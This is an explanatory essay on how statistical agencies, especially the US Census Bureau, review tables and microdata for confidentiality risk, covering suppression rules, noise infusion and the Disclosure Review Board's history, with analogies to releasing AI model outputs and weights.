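# What statistical agencies' disclosure review teaches about reviewing the outputs of AI systems

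## What disclosure review is and how it resembles the review of AI outputs

Disclosure review means checking statistics, data files and research results before an organisation releases them, to make sure that nobody can use them to learn confidential information about a particular person, household or business. National statistical agencies do a great deal of it. A census office, for example, promises to keep people's answers confidential, but it exists to publish useful information drawn from them. A release that breaks the promise is a *disclosure*, and the methods for making one less likely are called *disclosure control* (American agencies usually say disclosure avoidance or disclosure limitation).

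Organisations that build and run AI systems now face a similar problem. They hold data they must not reveal, such as patient records or the private conversations of millions of users. They also want to release something derived from that data, such as a trained model, a report on how people use a chatbot, or the chatbot's next answer. A person or program has to decide whether each release is safe, either before or while it goes out. Statistical agencies have been making such decisions for about fifty years.

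### The legal duty

For the US Census Bureau, the duty comes from Title 13 of the United States Code. With a few exceptions, Section 9, which the Bureau's *Title 13* page reproduces, forbids staff to use people's answers for anything except statistics, to let anyone but sworn staff look at an individual return, or to publish anything from which a reader could identify a particular person's or business's data. The oath binds employees for life, according to the Bureau's *Title 13, U.S. Code*, and breaking it can bring up to five years in prison.

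The census is much older than this duty. From 1790 to 1840 the law required census takers to post the returns in public, so that anyone missing or wrongly listed could come forward. *Census Confidentiality and Privacy*, the Bureau's history of its own practice up to 2002, traces the slow change after that. In 1910 Congress first barred the Bureau from publishing figures that might identify a business. During the First World War, the Bureau gave draft boards and the Justice Department transcripts of individual census records, which the law then allowed. Congress extended the ban to figures that might identify individuals only with the act for the 1930 census. Title 13 dates from 1954.

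Section 9 sets no minimum number of people behind a figure and no acceptable probability of a match. It also doesn't specify who the reader is or what else that reader might know. Agencies have had to decide all of this themselves.

European law goes further in considering who the reader is. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's privacy regulators, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. Under the guidelines, the same information can be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another, depending on the means each is reasonably likely to use to identify someone. One of the cases behind this concerned a press release by an EU body. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned that a press release is meant for journalists, some of them investigative reporters with more research skill than the average person, so the test had to include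 what those reporters could work out.

### Three kinds of disclosure

Statisticians distinguish three kinds of disclosure, following a 1993 definition by George Duncan and colleagues. The first two examples below come from the European agencies' manual, *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* (Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues, 2025). The third comes from *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods*, a primer for US federal agencies.

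- **Identity disclosure**: someone works out whom a record or figure describes. A table of 70 people in one area, by sex and marital status, shows exactly one single woman, and her neighbours know who she is.
- **Attribute disclosure**: someone learns a new confidential fact about a person. A second table of the same 70 people adds hours worked, and the single woman turns up in the lowest band, 15 hours or less.
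- **Disclosure by inference**: someone estimates a confidential value with high confidence from a pattern in the figures. If income closely follows house prices, anyone who looks up what a neighbour paid for a house can estimate the neighbour's income.

Linking a nameless record or figure to the person it describes, as the single woman's neighbours do, is also called *re-identification*. Hundepool and colleagues give an example from the 2001 UK census, in which an area of 184 people had only one man aged 85 or over. Without disclosure control, a further table by health would have shown everyone living there that he was in poor health and had a limiting long-term illness.

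A table can cause attribute disclosure without singling anyone out. The US primer has a table of people receiving Social Security benefits, by county and monthly amount, in which one county has just two beneficiaries, both receiving $40 to $59. A reader who knows that a particular person in that county receives benefits can learn roughly how much, without working out which of the two beneficiaries that person is. The Social Security Administration's rules bar any table that would let a reader place a person's benefit within a $50 interval, so they prohibit this one.

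Whether inference counts as disclosure is contested, but most agencies do not treat it as disclosure. The primer gives two reasons. First, statistics exist largely to let people infer relationships between variables, so an agency that banned inference would publish very little. Second, a pattern across a population often predicts little about any one member. How well the second reason holds depends on the data, and the primer makes an exception for unusually close statistical associations.

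The EDPB instead counts an inference only if it relies on the individual's own data. One can test this by comparing a release produced with the person's records to one produced without them. If the neighbour's income is just as easy to guess without the neighbour's record, the guess rests on knowledge about people in general and does not count. If including the record makes the guess significantly better, the release is leaking information about the neighbour.

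### Microdata, tables and subtraction

Agencies publish data mainly in two forms. A *microdata* file has one record per person, household or business, and the agency has removed names, addresses and other direct identifiers. A *table* gives totals for groups, such as the number of unemployed people in a district or the combined turnover of all the bakeries in a region.

Reviewers worry about different things in microdata and in tables. Anyone who recognises the person in a microdata record usually learns many other details about them, so agencies generally treat identification in microdata as disclosure in itself. Recognising someone in a table may reveal nothing more about them. The single woman in the first table above loses little privacy until the second table comes out. Agencies reviewing tables therefore concentrate on attribute disclosure, but Hundepool and colleagues note that several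 also protect against identification alone, partly because a table full of ones looks careless to the people who have to fill in the next survey.

Tables have a weakness of their own, which is that readers can subtract one from another. Statisticians call this *differencing*. Ritchie (2023), in *The SACRO guide to statistical output checking*, a manual for people who check researchers' results, gives a small example. A researcher reports that mean earnings in a village of 16 people are £49,125. The researcher then decides that the highest earner is distorting the picture, leaves that person out, and reports a mean of £32,400 for the other 15. Multiplying each mean by the number of people behind it gives the totals:

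- 16 × £49,125 = £786,000
- 15 × £32,400 = £486,000

The difference is £300,000, which is what the highest earner made. Each mean covers at least 15 people, above the minimum of 5 or 10 that most organisations set. Dropping an outlier is also ordinary research practice.

Boundary changes can produce the same effect even when nobody chooses to leave anyone out. In another of the European handbook's invented examples, an agency publishes the number of men and women living alone in one neighbourhood, by hours worked, using its 1991 boundary and then its slightly different 2001 boundary. Every count in both tables is 39 or more. But subtracting one table from the other gives the counts for a sliver of land with five people, and shows that the only woman among them works more than 30 hours a week.

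So a reviewer who looks at a release on its own can pass one that is unsafe when combined with others. The reviewer has to know what the agency has already published, and ideally what it will publish next. The US primer raises the same concern about online systems that let users build their own tables, where a sequence of queries might expose a confidential figure even though each query is protected separately. Extending the subtraction across a great many tables to recover the individual records is called *database reconstruction*.

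### Risk against utility

An agency could avoid all of this by publishing nothing. Duncan and colleagues charted the problem in 2001, with disclosure risk on one axis and *utility*, meaning how useful the release remains for its legitimate users, on the other. Both are low if the agency publishes nothing and high if it publishes the original data. The agency decides how much risk it will tolerate and then looks for the most useful release within that limit.

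In the benefits table, the county with two beneficiaries is not the only one that breaks the $50 rule. Another has 16 beneficiaries, all receiving between $40 and $79. Merging those two counties does not help, since the combined row still runs from $40 to $79. The primer's solution is to merge each of them with a larger neighbour. The table then passes, but it no longer has separate figures for any of the four counties. Publishing less detail in this way is called *coarsening*. An agency can also withhold a figure, or keep the detail and alter the figures slightly so that no reader can rely on any single one of them. Each method gives up some utility for some protection.

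The chart's weak point is its risk axis. Ritchie argues that statistical estimates of re-identification risk are generally meaningless because they cannot account for what an attacker already knows. The guide recommends assuming that an output is safe and then asking whether any plausible chain of events would lead to a breach. For instance, the highest wage on a scatter plot becomes a problem if all the data come from one company and the top earner is obviously its chief executive. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one person's data can change the probability of any published result, is the best-known attempt to avoid guesses about the attacker. Ritchie's approach suits a facility whose staff know who the researchers are, but it is harder to defend for a file on the open internet, where the agency doesn't know who is looking.

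### The Five Safes

Who is looking, and under what conditions, is the subject of the Five Safes, the framework that most agencies and research facilities now use to plan access to confidential data. It began in 2003 as a proposal to the board of the UK Office for National Statistics for a *secure research facility*, a controlled environment where approved researchers analyse confidential data and from which nothing leaves unchecked. Ritchie, in *The ‘Five Safes’*, puts it as five questions:

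- **Projects**: is this use of the data appropriate?
- **People**: can the researchers be trusted to use it in an appropriate manner?
- **Settings**: does the facility limit unauthorised use?
- **Data**: is there a disclosure risk in the data itself?
- **Outputs**: are the statistical results free of disclosure?

The answer to each question falls on a scale, and an agency can be lax on one question if it is strict on others. *The Present and Future of the Five Safes Framework* (Green and Ritchie, 2023) illustrates this with three versions of the same dataset.

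| How people get the data | Projects | People | Settings | Outputs | Data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open file on the internet | No control | No control | No control | No control | Very high: full anonymisation |
| Download under licence | Some: online application | Some: licence | Some: online guidance | No control | High: little geographical detail, for example |
| Secure research facility | High: human review of the application | High: compulsory training | High: isolated environment | High: staff review every output | Minimal: direct identifiers removed |

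All of the protection for the open file has to be in the data, because the agency controls nothing else after release. In the secure facility, the data are close to their original state, and four other controls make up for the weaker protection in the data.

Output review is one layer among five and depends on the others, whether the reviewer is a single checker or a committee such as the Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board. Ritchie acknowledges that output checkers look for mistakes and poor statistics by honest researchers. They do not look for a researcher who falsifies results to smuggle data out, because they probably could not detect one. Keeping such a person away is the job of the "people" layer.

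Some critics call the framework a box-ticking exercise, and Green and Ritchie concede that it can be one. It supplies questions but no answers. They mention a UK government body that calls itself "Five Safes compliant", a phrase they consider meaningless.

### Three kinds of AI release

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called weights, which training tunes until the function reproduces patterns in the data. A researcher might train one on patient records inside a secure research facility and ask to take it away. The facility would then be releasing a file of weights to the researcher, and to everyone else if the researcher publishes it. According to *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, 2026), such a file may fall anywhere between a summary statistic and a copy of the original records, depending on how much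 detail about individuals the model has retained. Recipients can copy and examine the file without limit, and the facility cannot take it back, so staff have to check it before it leaves, like any other output. *A hierarchical approach for assessing the vulnerability of tree-based classification models* (2025) describes such checks as well understood for traditional statistics, but cites a study of UK facilities that found both knowledge and tools lacking for machine learning.

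A company that runs a chatbot holds what its users typed, which can include medical worries, legal trouble and business plans. It may want to tell the public what people use the chatbot for. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes how Anthropic, the company behind the chatbot Claude, does this. An AI system summarises each conversation, groups similar ones and describes each group, and the company's analysts see only these descriptions. Anthropic then published findings from a million conversations. Anthropic is the releaser here, and it releases written descriptions with figures attached, first to its own analysts and then to the public. Its definition of private information covers small organisations as well as people, including a business with 15 staff, much as Title 13 protects establishments as well as individuals.

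When a chatbot answers a user, the company that operates it releases text to whoever asked the question. The confidential material might be in the training data or in files that the chatbot can consult. Brännvall and colleagues class this as a query service. The company keeps the model's weights, decides who may ask and what the system will answer, and can shut the service down, but users keep the answers they have already received. The user expects a reply within seconds, so any review has to happen while the system is producing the reply.

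## Rules of thumb for business tables and why hiding one figure is not enough

In business statistics, one or two large companies can account for nearly all of a total. Anyone in the brewing trade knows which brewery is the biggest in the region, so a sales figure for all the region's breweries may come close to revealing that brewery's sales. An agency can disguise a person with unusual characteristics without doing much harm to the statistics, but this is harder with a dominant employer because, as *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (2025) notes, large companies' contributions are important to study.

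In business tables, agencies protect amounts such as sales, but they rarely hide how many businesses a figure covers, since so much about a business is public anyway. *An Overview of Disclosure Principles* (Sullivan, 1992) gives the example of a state with one candy store, which sold $1,000 worth of goods, and two fruit stores with combined sales of $2,400. Publishing both figures would tell everyone what the candy store sold and let each fruit store subtract its own sales to learn the other's. Statisticians call a table entry a *cell*, and a cell is *sensitive* if publishing it would reveal too much about one contributor.

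### Three rules for finding a sensitive figure

Suppose a region has four breweries, with annual sales of $100 million, $40 million, $5 million and $3 million, and an agency wants to publish the total of $148 million. Agencies commonly use three rules to decide whether they can publish such a total. *Magnitude tabular data*, the European handbook's chapter on business tables, gives them as formulas. Below, N is the number of contributors, X is the total, and x₁, x₂ and so on are the contributions from largest to smallest.

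| Rule | The cell is unsafe if | Likely attacker | The four breweries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum count, n = 3 | N < n | A contributor who subtracts its own figure | Safe: there are 4 |
| (n,k) dominance, n = 1, k = 75 | x₁ > k% of X | An outsider who treats the total as an estimate of the largest | Safe: 100 is 67.6% of 148 |
| (n,k) dominance, n = 2, k = 85 | x₁ + x₂ > k% of X | The second-largest contributor | Unsafe: 140 is 94.6% of 148 |
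| p%, p = 10 | X − x₁ − x₂ < p% of x₁ | The second-largest contributor | Unsafe: 8 is less than 10 |

The minimum count only prevents exact disclosure. Three is the smallest number at which no single contributor can work out another's figure by subtraction. A minimum of three fails if somebody knows several contributions, such as a financial adviser who works for three of the four breweries. An agency that worries about three contributors' figures being pooled has to raise the minimum to five.

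The dominance rule deals with approximate disclosure. A total is an upper limit on each contribution, and the more one company dominates, the closer that limit comes to the company's own figure. With n = 1, however, the rule doesn't account for what the second-largest company knows. In one of the handbook's examples, a cell totals 100,000 and the two largest contributions are 50,000 and 49,000. The largest company has only 50% of the total, so the cell passes a (1,90) rule. But the second-largest company can subtract its own 49,000 and conclude that the largest company's figure is at most 51,000, which is only 2% too high.

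The p% rule starts from that subtraction. The second brewery subtracts its own 40 million from the 148 million total and learns that the largest sold at most 108 million. The largest actually sold 100 million, so the estimate is 8% too high. With p = 10, the agency wants an error of at least 10%, so this total fails the rule. The error is the 8 million that the two small breweries sold between them. No other brewery acting alone can get proportionally closer to a rival's figure, so if the largest company is safe from the second-largest, every company is safe from every other.

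This assumes that the second brewery knows very little about the small ones. *Methods for Tabular Data*, a chapter of the Federal Committee on Statistical Methodology's *Report on Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methodology* (2005), assumes an error of up to 100%, so the second brewery's estimate of a small brewery's sales could be anywhere from zero to twice the true figure. A variant called the pq rule lets the agency assume a better-informed attacker, who can estimate the small contributions to within q%. The cell is then unsafe if X − x₁ − x₂ is less than p/q times x₁. With p = 10 and q = 50, the small breweries would need combined sales of at least 20 million before the agency could publish.

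Both chapters prefer the p% rule to dominance. A (2,k) dominance rule accounts for the second-largest company, but it measures the error against the whole total rather than the company at risk, so it sometimes hides figures unnecessarily. *Magnitude tabular data* gives an example with a total of 110,000 and top contributions of 52,000 and 50,000. The second company's best estimate of the first's contribution is 60,000, about 15% too high, so the cell passes the p% rule with p = 10. The matching dominance rule, with k = 90.9, would still hide the cell.

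### Why safe figures have to go too

The breweries fail the p% rule, so the agency replaces the 148 with a D, the letter that the Census Bureau prints in place of a withheld figure. This is a *primary suppression*. But the cell belongs to a larger table of sales, in millions of dollars:

| | North | South | Islands | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | 210 | 330 | 9 | 549 |
| Breweries | D | 61 | 1 | 210 |
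| Dairies | 120 | 190 | 2 | 312 |
| Total | 478 | 581 | 12 | 1,071 |

A reader can subtract along the row: 210 − 61 − 1 = 148. Hiding a second brewery figure prevents this, but the reader can still subtract down the North column, where 478 − 210 − 120 is also 148. The agency therefore has to hide another figure in the row and another in the column, then protect each of those from subtraction in the same way. The smallest pattern that prevents exact recovery is a rectangle of four cells. Statisticians call the three that were safe to publish *complementary suppressions*.

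To lose as little data as possible, the agency might use the tiny Islands figures and hide breweries and dairies in both the North and the Islands. That removes 123 million of harmless sales from the table (1 + 120 + 2). Nobody can now calculate the North brewery figure exactly. However, bakeries account for 9 of the 12 million sold in the Islands, so the two hidden Islands figures must add up to 3 million. Breweries there sold between 0 and 3 million, which puts the North breweries between 146 and 149 million. The second-largest brewery can subtract its own 40 million from 149 million and learn that its rival sold at most 109 million, which is still within 10% of the truth. To satisfy the rule, the upper limit for the North breweries has to be at least 150 million.

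Hiding breweries and dairies in the North and the South does work. The range for the North breweries becomes 0 to 209, but the agency has to hide 371 million of harmless sales instead of 123 million.

With a table this small, anyone can find the range by hand. For bigger ones, people use *linear programming*, a standard method of finding the largest or smallest value a quantity can take under linear equations and limits. Each published row and column supplies an equation, and no hidden sales figure can be negative. This gives the highest and lowest possible value of every hidden cell. An attacker can run the same calculation on the published table, so agencies run it before publishing to check that no range is too narrow. The Census Bureau and Statistics Canada have had software for such audits since the mid-1970s.

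Inspecting a table by eye is not a reliable way to tell whether its hidden cells are protected. *Statistical Disclosure Limitation Methods* has an invented table of delinquent children in four counties, by the education of the head of the household. Six of its 16 cells are sensitive. One attempt at protection fails even though it looks sound, with nine cells hidden and at least two of them in every row and column. Adding two of the rows together and subtracting two of the columns cancels every unknown except one, and reveals that one county has exactly one delinquent child from the most educated group of households. A different choice of nine cells is safe. McKenna and Haubach (2019), in *Legacy Techniques and Current Research in Disclosure Avoidance*, consider it "practically impossible" to choose complementary cells correctly by hand unless the table is very small and simple.

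Even a wide range for each hidden cell may not protect a company that appears in several cells. Suppose the North's largest brewer also made 55 of the 61 million in the South. The pattern that worked above hides both cells, but anyone can subtract the Islands figure from the brewery total to learn that the two cells add up to 209 million. The second-largest brewer can then subtract its own 40 million to get an upper limit of 169 million on its rival's combined sales, which are really 155 million. That limit is only 9% too high, so the rule is broken again, this time for the company as a whole. The Census Bureau has to protect a company's total as well as each of its sites, and its software allows for this.

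### What suppression costs

The delinquency table loses nine of its 16 figures to protect six. The size of the loss depends heavily on which cells are hidden. Sullivan compares two ways to protect the same cell in a small table. One hides 103,463 in harmless sales and the other hides 19,971. Software usually looks for the pattern that hides the smallest total value. According to *Methods for Tabular Data*, this tends to blank out many small cells, which analysts don't generally consider the best result. The programs also protect sensitive cells one at a time instead of all together, so they hide more than they need to.

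The losses are largest in fine local detail. The Census Bureau's County Business Patterns tracks employment by county and industry back to 1946. Most of its county-by-industry figures are withheld to protect confidentiality, according to *Imputing Missing Values in the US Census Bureau's County Business Patterns* (Eckert, Fort and colleagues, 2020), which uses linear programming to estimate them. The Upjohn Institute, an employment research organisation, offers a database built in a similar way. These estimates do not necessarily break the p% rule, which permits rough guesses, but they show that outsiders do run the calculation that agencies worry about, in these cases because they needed the missing data for research.

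### Where the numbers come from

Only the minimum of three in these rules follows from arithmetic. The other numbers are judgements, and they have differed between agencies. *Current Federal Statistical Agency Practices*, a survey of 14 US agencies published in 2005, describes several of their rules. The Economic Research Service, part of the Department of Agriculture, required at least three reports and no company with 60% or more of the total, unless that company agreed in writing. The four breweries would fail this rule, although they pass the (1,75) rule in the table above. Another part of the department used a dominance rule for its regular crop and livestock estimates and the p% rule for its Census of Agriculture. Data from the Internal Revenue Service come with minimums that rise as the area shrinks, which McKenna and Haubach list as 5 companies for a national figure, 10 for a state,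 20 for most smaller areas and 100 for a ZIP code.

Agencies choose p partly by convention and partly by how many cells they are willing to hide. An agency that is used to dominance rules can pick the p that roughly reproduces them. For example, with p at 33.3, any cell where one company has more than 75% of the total will fail. *Magnitude tabular data* also allows an agency to treat the number of cells it used to hide as a maximum and lower p until it hides about that many. For European foreign trade statistics, agencies go further and protect only the companies that ask for it, because the normal rules would have hidden a very large share of the tables and for a long time few companies had complained.

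The Census Bureau does not publish its value of p, and both chapters recommend that other agencies keep theirs secret. *Methods for Tabular Data* explains why with an example. An agency sets p at 20 and picks its complementary cells so that nobody can estimate a hidden total to within less than 20%. An outsider runs the linear program and finds that the total lies between 80 and 120. If the outsider also knows that p is 20, they can work out that the total is exactly 100, and may then be able to find other hidden cells by subtraction. However, keeping p secret also prevents people outside the agency from judging whether it is high enough.

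### Changing the figures instead of hiding them

By the 1990s, keeping track of hidden cells had become a burden. An agency must keep a hidden cell hidden in every later table, and it can't use a cell it has already published to protect another. Customers also order special tables, each of which might undo the protection in an earlier one. Evans, Zayatz and Slanta of the Census Bureau called this tracking "a programming nightmare" in *Using Noise for Disclosure Limitation of Establishment Tabular Data* (1998). They proposed changing the companies' figures slightly before adding them up.

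The computer randomly chooses a direction, up or down, for each company. It then gives each of the company's sites a multiplier close to 1.1 for up or close to 0.9 for down. The 10% is only an illustration, because the real percentage is secret. The figures for all of a company's sites change in the same direction, because otherwise the changes might cancel out and leave the company's total almost exact. Upward and downward changes are equally likely and equally large, so the noise adds no consistent bias.

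When a total has many contributors, the increases and decreases largely cancel out, so the total changes little. A total dominated by one company changes by nearly as much as that company's figure does. In one of the proposal's examples, a cell with contributions of 10,000, 300 and 200 rises by 10.4%, while a cell with contributions of 10,000, 8,000 and 5,000 rises by only 3.6% with the same multipliers. Sensitive cells therefore receive most of the noise, and nobody has to identify them first.

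For the four breweries, multipliers of 1.1, 0.9, 1.1 and 0.9 would turn the total of 148 into 154.2. The second brewery subtracts its true sales of 40 and gets 114.2, which is 14% too high, but it can't tell whether the figure is too high or too low. A less protective draw of 0.9, 1.1, 1.1 and 0.9 gives a total of 142.2. The same subtraction then gives 102.2, which is very close to the truth, although the second brewery can't know that. Evans and colleagues planned to leave a sensitive cell blank, with a warning flag, if it happened to receive too little noise. They would also have blanked cells with so much noise that they were too unreliable to use.

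Later users of the method could fill those gaps. *Disclosure Avoidance Techniques at the U.S. Census Bureau* (Lauger, Wisniewski and McKenna, 2014) lists showing data in every cell of every table as one of the method's advantages. Because the protection is already in the underlying data, the agency needs no complementary suppressions, and a reader who subtracts one table from another gets only the sum of some altered figures. Each site keeps the same multiplier throughout, so the tables add up and agree with each other. The drawback is that figures for small places with one big employer, which suppression would have withheld, are published but may be wrong by 10% or so.

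By 2014 the Bureau had moved County Business Patterns and several other products to noise, but it kept suppression for the main Economic Census, held every five years. Wang, of the Bureau's Economic Statistical Methods Division, said suppression by linear programming was still in production there in 2024. In 2023 the Bureau of Economic Analysis was looking into noise, partly because it hoped for a simpler process (Bockrath and Yorgason, 2023, *Exploring Noise Infusion for Disclosure Avoidance at BEA*). A 2026 order has since banned noise from US statistics.

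### What the rules leave out

The p% rule needs only three numbers and one comparison per cell. A program can apply it to a whole economic census, two reviewers using the same p will always agree, and a new employee can learn it in an afternoon. Staff who check researchers' results in secure facilities use minimum counts for similar reasons. Choosing complementary cells is much harder to teach. Evans and colleagues thought the method was very difficult to follow without a background in linear programming, and at the Census Bureau the Disclosure Review Board was responsible for keeping practice consistent across departments.

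A rule this simple ignores everything outside the cell, including earlier tables that could be used for differencing and figures that companies publish about themselves. *Magnitude tabular data* gives the hypothetical example of a cell with 100 companies, 99 of which are on the stock market and have to publish the figures that went into the total. If the companies are of similar size, the cell easily passes all three rules. But anyone can add up the 99 published figures and subtract the sum from the total to get the private company's exact figure. A minimum count would catch this case only if the agency withheld every cell with fewer than 101 contributors.

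## The Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board

At the US Census Bureau, a committee of staff called the Disclosure Review Board judges the risks that rules for single cells leave out. McKenna (2019) describes how the board developed in *A History of the U.S. Census Bureau's Disclosure Review Board*. McKenna, who wrote earlier papers under the name Zayatz, chaired the board from 2002 to 2016, so this is an insider's account.

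### From a microdata panel to a single board

The Bureau set up a Microdata Review Panel in 1981. About five members came from the divisions that ran the census and the household surveys, and two from the policy office and the division that served data users. They met once a month, sometimes discussed the same file at three meetings, and stayed until they changed jobs, retired or died. Almost no records of the panel survive, so McKenna relied mainly on personal memory and the memories of former colleagues.

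The panel reviewed only microdata. Staff applied disclosure control to tables too, but no group checked the results before publication. In the early 1990s, a panel member discovered that the census division was about to publish tables with six dimensions for small areas. A dimension is a characteristic, such as age or marital status, and each extra one spreads the same people over more cells. Six characteristics with five categories each produce 15,625 cells. In an area of 4,000 people, most would be empty and many of the others would contain one person. A one-person cell links six facts about that person, much as a microdata record does.

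The panel therefore wanted to review the tables as microdata. The census division replied that tables were outside the panel's jurisdiction. The dispute went to the Bureau's executives, and the tables ended up with fewer dimensions, but the same argument was obviously going to come up again.

Around the same time, the Bureau's confidentiality researchers were writing new suppression software for the 1992 Economic Census. They thought other economic surveys could use it and talked to the divisions responsible. Most staff there still chose by hand which cells to hide. They also followed different rules from one another, and McKenna recalls that nobody wanted to change anything. The panel and the researchers proposed a single board to review every product before publication, and the board began work in 1995.

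Other agencies set up boards for related reasons. At the National Center for Health Statistics, one confidentiality officer was responsible for the reviews until 1998, with help from colleagues who knew the subject. *Panel on Disclosure Review Boards of Federal Agencies* (Scheuren, Hoy and colleagues, 2000) explains that this stopped working because the agency was releasing more files, and several health surveys shared respondents or drew their samples from the same source. A reviewer therefore had to consider how each file might connect with the others. A board also kept a record of its decisions, so it did not have to consider every issue from scratch.

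### How a review works

The Census Bureau's board has nine voting members. In 2000, three were permanent: the chair, a representative of the policy office and the principal researcher on disclosure control. The other six came in rotation from the divisions that produce the data. McKenna argues that the board could not function without them, because they know how each survey selects its sample, how staff edit the answers and what the division plans to publish next. This arrangement also gives two-thirds of the votes to people from divisions that want to publish.

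A project manager starts a review by sending the chair a memo, preferably one or two months before the planned release. The manager attaches the questionnaire, a list of variables, an outline of the tables or file, and often some trial tables that show where the data are thin. The most important attachment is a checklist. Zayatz (2007), in *Disclosure Review*, the Bureau's internal standard, describes the information it collects:

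- which disclosure control methods the division has used
- what similar data the Bureau or anyone else has already released that could help identify people or businesses
- how the release differs from last year's, if the board approved one.

For a repeated survey, the manager can send a memo instead of a checklist if the geography, variables and protection haven't changed. Monthly and quarterly economic releases require neither a memo nor a checklist.

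The board also has standard limits, many of which are listed in *Challenges Facing the Disclosure Review Board at Census* (Wisniewski and Newman, 2016). In a public microdata file, every area named must have at least 100,000 people and every category at least 10,000 people nationwide. Staff also replace extreme values with a cap, a method called *topcoding*. The cap on age must cover at least the oldest 0.5% of people. In *special tabulations*, which are tables that a customer orders, counts from 1 to 7 become 4 and larger counts are rounded to the nearest multiple of 5. These tables generally have no more than three or four dimensions, so the six-dimensional tables of the early 1990s would exceed this limit.

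Limits like these do not settle every case. Wisniewski and Newman give the example of someone who wants the same table for every county in the United States. The table may be fine for a large county in California, but Loving County, Texas, had only 112 people in 2015.

In 2000, the board met for an hour each week and handled about two requests a week. For a new or much-changed product, the chair could invite the requester to present it and answer questions. The members then discussed the disclosure risk and suggested ways to reduce it, such as merging sparse categories or using larger areas. The board can approve a request, approve it with changes or deny it. In 2000, the members decided by consensus and kept talking if anyone had strong objections. By 2016, six of the nine members had to agree. Six was also the quorum, so when only six attended, one dissenter could block a decision.

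A division that disagrees with the board can appeal to the Data Stewardship Executive Policy Committee, a group of senior executives that has set the Bureau's privacy policy and overseen the board since 2001. Appeals are rare, and the committee's decision is final.

The board rules on new methods as well as individual products. In 1998 it approved the use of noise in economic tables for the first time, after tests on a survey of freight shipments. The Internal Revenue Service also had to approve the change, because it supplies tax records to the Bureau.

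Since 2011, the Bureau has also required every division that releases confidential data to appoint at least one *disclosure avoidance officer*. The officer helps prepare the request and checks the product before the board sees it. After the board rules, the officer uses a second checklist to confirm that staff applied the protection correctly and made any changes the board required. The division can publish only after the officer signs off.

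Officers can also approve some products without the board. The Bureau produces thousands of products a year, far more than nine people could discuss in weekly meetings. Under the *bypass* process, a certified officer may release a product if the data and the statistics meet conditions set in advance. Officers check most results from researchers in the Bureau's secure facilities against a handbook, without sending them to the board. The board reviews a result if it covers an area smaller than a state or if the researcher wants an exception to a rule, and all microdata go to the full board.

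The bypass leaves the board more time for difficult cases. However, the officer works for the division that wants to publish, and the process depends on somebody recognising which cases are difficult.

### What the board caught

The board's best-known refusal involved survey data about teenagers. The 1996 welfare reform law required the Census Bureau to study the law's effects on families, and part of the resulting survey asked 12- to 17-year-olds about sex, alcohol and drugs. The Bureau promised to keep their answers confidential. Staff then asked the board to approve two public files, one about households and one about the teenagers.

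The two files had variables in common, so they were easy to link. A parent could find the family's record in the household file, link it to the adolescent file and read what their child had said. The usual limits on geographic detail offered little protection, because the parent already knew every detail of the household. The board refused the request, which dismayed the staff who had worked on the survey, and took the matter to the Bureau's executives. The executives decided that researchers could use the adolescent file only inside the Bureau's secure facilities.

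A similar problem arose in 1997 without any publication. A woman had answered a survey for her household and mentioned an earlier marriage. When she was unavailable for the next interview, the interviewer spoke to her husband and, to save time, repeated her previous answers to him. He had not known about the marriage. A board that reviews publications could not have prevented this, so the Bureau introduced a separate policy for interviews. It also rewrote its confidentiality notices to explain that it cannot keep one household member's answers confidential from another.

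To help the board find risks its members might not imagine, staff run *re-identification studies*, in which they act as attackers. For microdata, they look for unusual combinations of characteristics, find an outside dataset with the same variables, and link the two. They then compare the proposed matches with the true identities, which only the Bureau has. McKenna calls this last step vital because a person whose characteristics are unique in a survey sample often shares them with several other people in the population. For tables, staff try to combine cells from different tables into something like individual records.

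Summer interns made a few small attempts to re-identify people in the Bureau's data in the early 1990s and found nothing of substance. Later studies of three large household surveys, and of custom tables for transport planners, identified risky variables. Staff responded by adding noise, merging categories or dropping variables from some tables. The Bureau keeps the results confidential, so outsiders know the studies led to changes but not how often the attempts succeeded.

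### A sound decision, wrongly carried out

In 2010, the board approved a product on condition that staff add a small amount of random noise to one variable for some respondents, but the programmer added systematic noise instead.

Suppose the variable was age and the noise was two years. Random noise would make about half the people two years older and the rest two years younger, so their average age would hardly change. Making everyone two years older would raise the average by two years. It would also protect people less, since anyone who discovered the pattern could subtract the two years.

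McKenna says that the error biased the estimates and that a few users told the Bureau something was wrong. The Bureau quickly took the data off its website, corrected them and republished them. McKenna does not name the product or the variable.

McKenna describes the programmer as probably the best at the Bureau at the time, so lack of skill does not explain the mistake. The trouble was that the board made a statistical decision and left the division to carry it out, often through programmers who were not statisticians. Under the 2007 standard, the board had to advise, decide, tell the division and keep records, but it did not have to look at the finished product.

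The Bureau created the disclosure avoidance officers in response. Their checklist has to cover both whether staff applied a method and whether they applied it correctly. In 2010, a reviewer who asked only whether the programmer had added noise would have missed the error, because the programmer had added it, but incorrectly.

### Altered ages that outsiders could not check

A more serious error lasted for years. Alexander, Davern and Stevenson (2010), in *Inaccurate Age and Sex Data in the Census PUMS Files*, compared the Bureau's public microdata with its published tables, which come from larger sets of the same records. For ages up to 64, population estimates from the main public file for the 2000 census were within 1.5% of the tables, but at 65 they diverged. The file's estimate of the number of women aged 65 was 895,052, about one-sixth below the published count of 1,079,328.

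The American Community Survey, a large annual survey, had similar errors from 2003 to 2006. In the files for 2003 and 2004, men aged 65 and 66 outnumbered women of the same ages. Normally there are about 87 men for every 100 women at those ages, because men die younger.

The missing women were probably still in the files. There were too many women in their early 70s and 80s, and too many men aged 65, so Alexander and colleagues suspected that the Bureau's procedures had changed people's ages or sex. That would distort any statistic that varies with age. For instance, women in their 70s seemed much more likely to have a job than they were, presumably because some were really in their 60s. Thousands of researchers had used the files, and government agencies used such data to plan programmes for older people.

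After Alexander and colleagues contacted the Bureau, it acknowledged the problem in notes to users in October 2008 and April 2009. The Bureau attributed the problem to disclosure control but did not name the method. Its later correction, *Age Adjustments in the 2006 ACS Single-Year Public Use Microdata Sample*, identified the method as *age perturbation*, which randomly adjusts some people's reported ages. The Bureau would not explain how staff had misapplied it, saying the details might help someone undo the protection.

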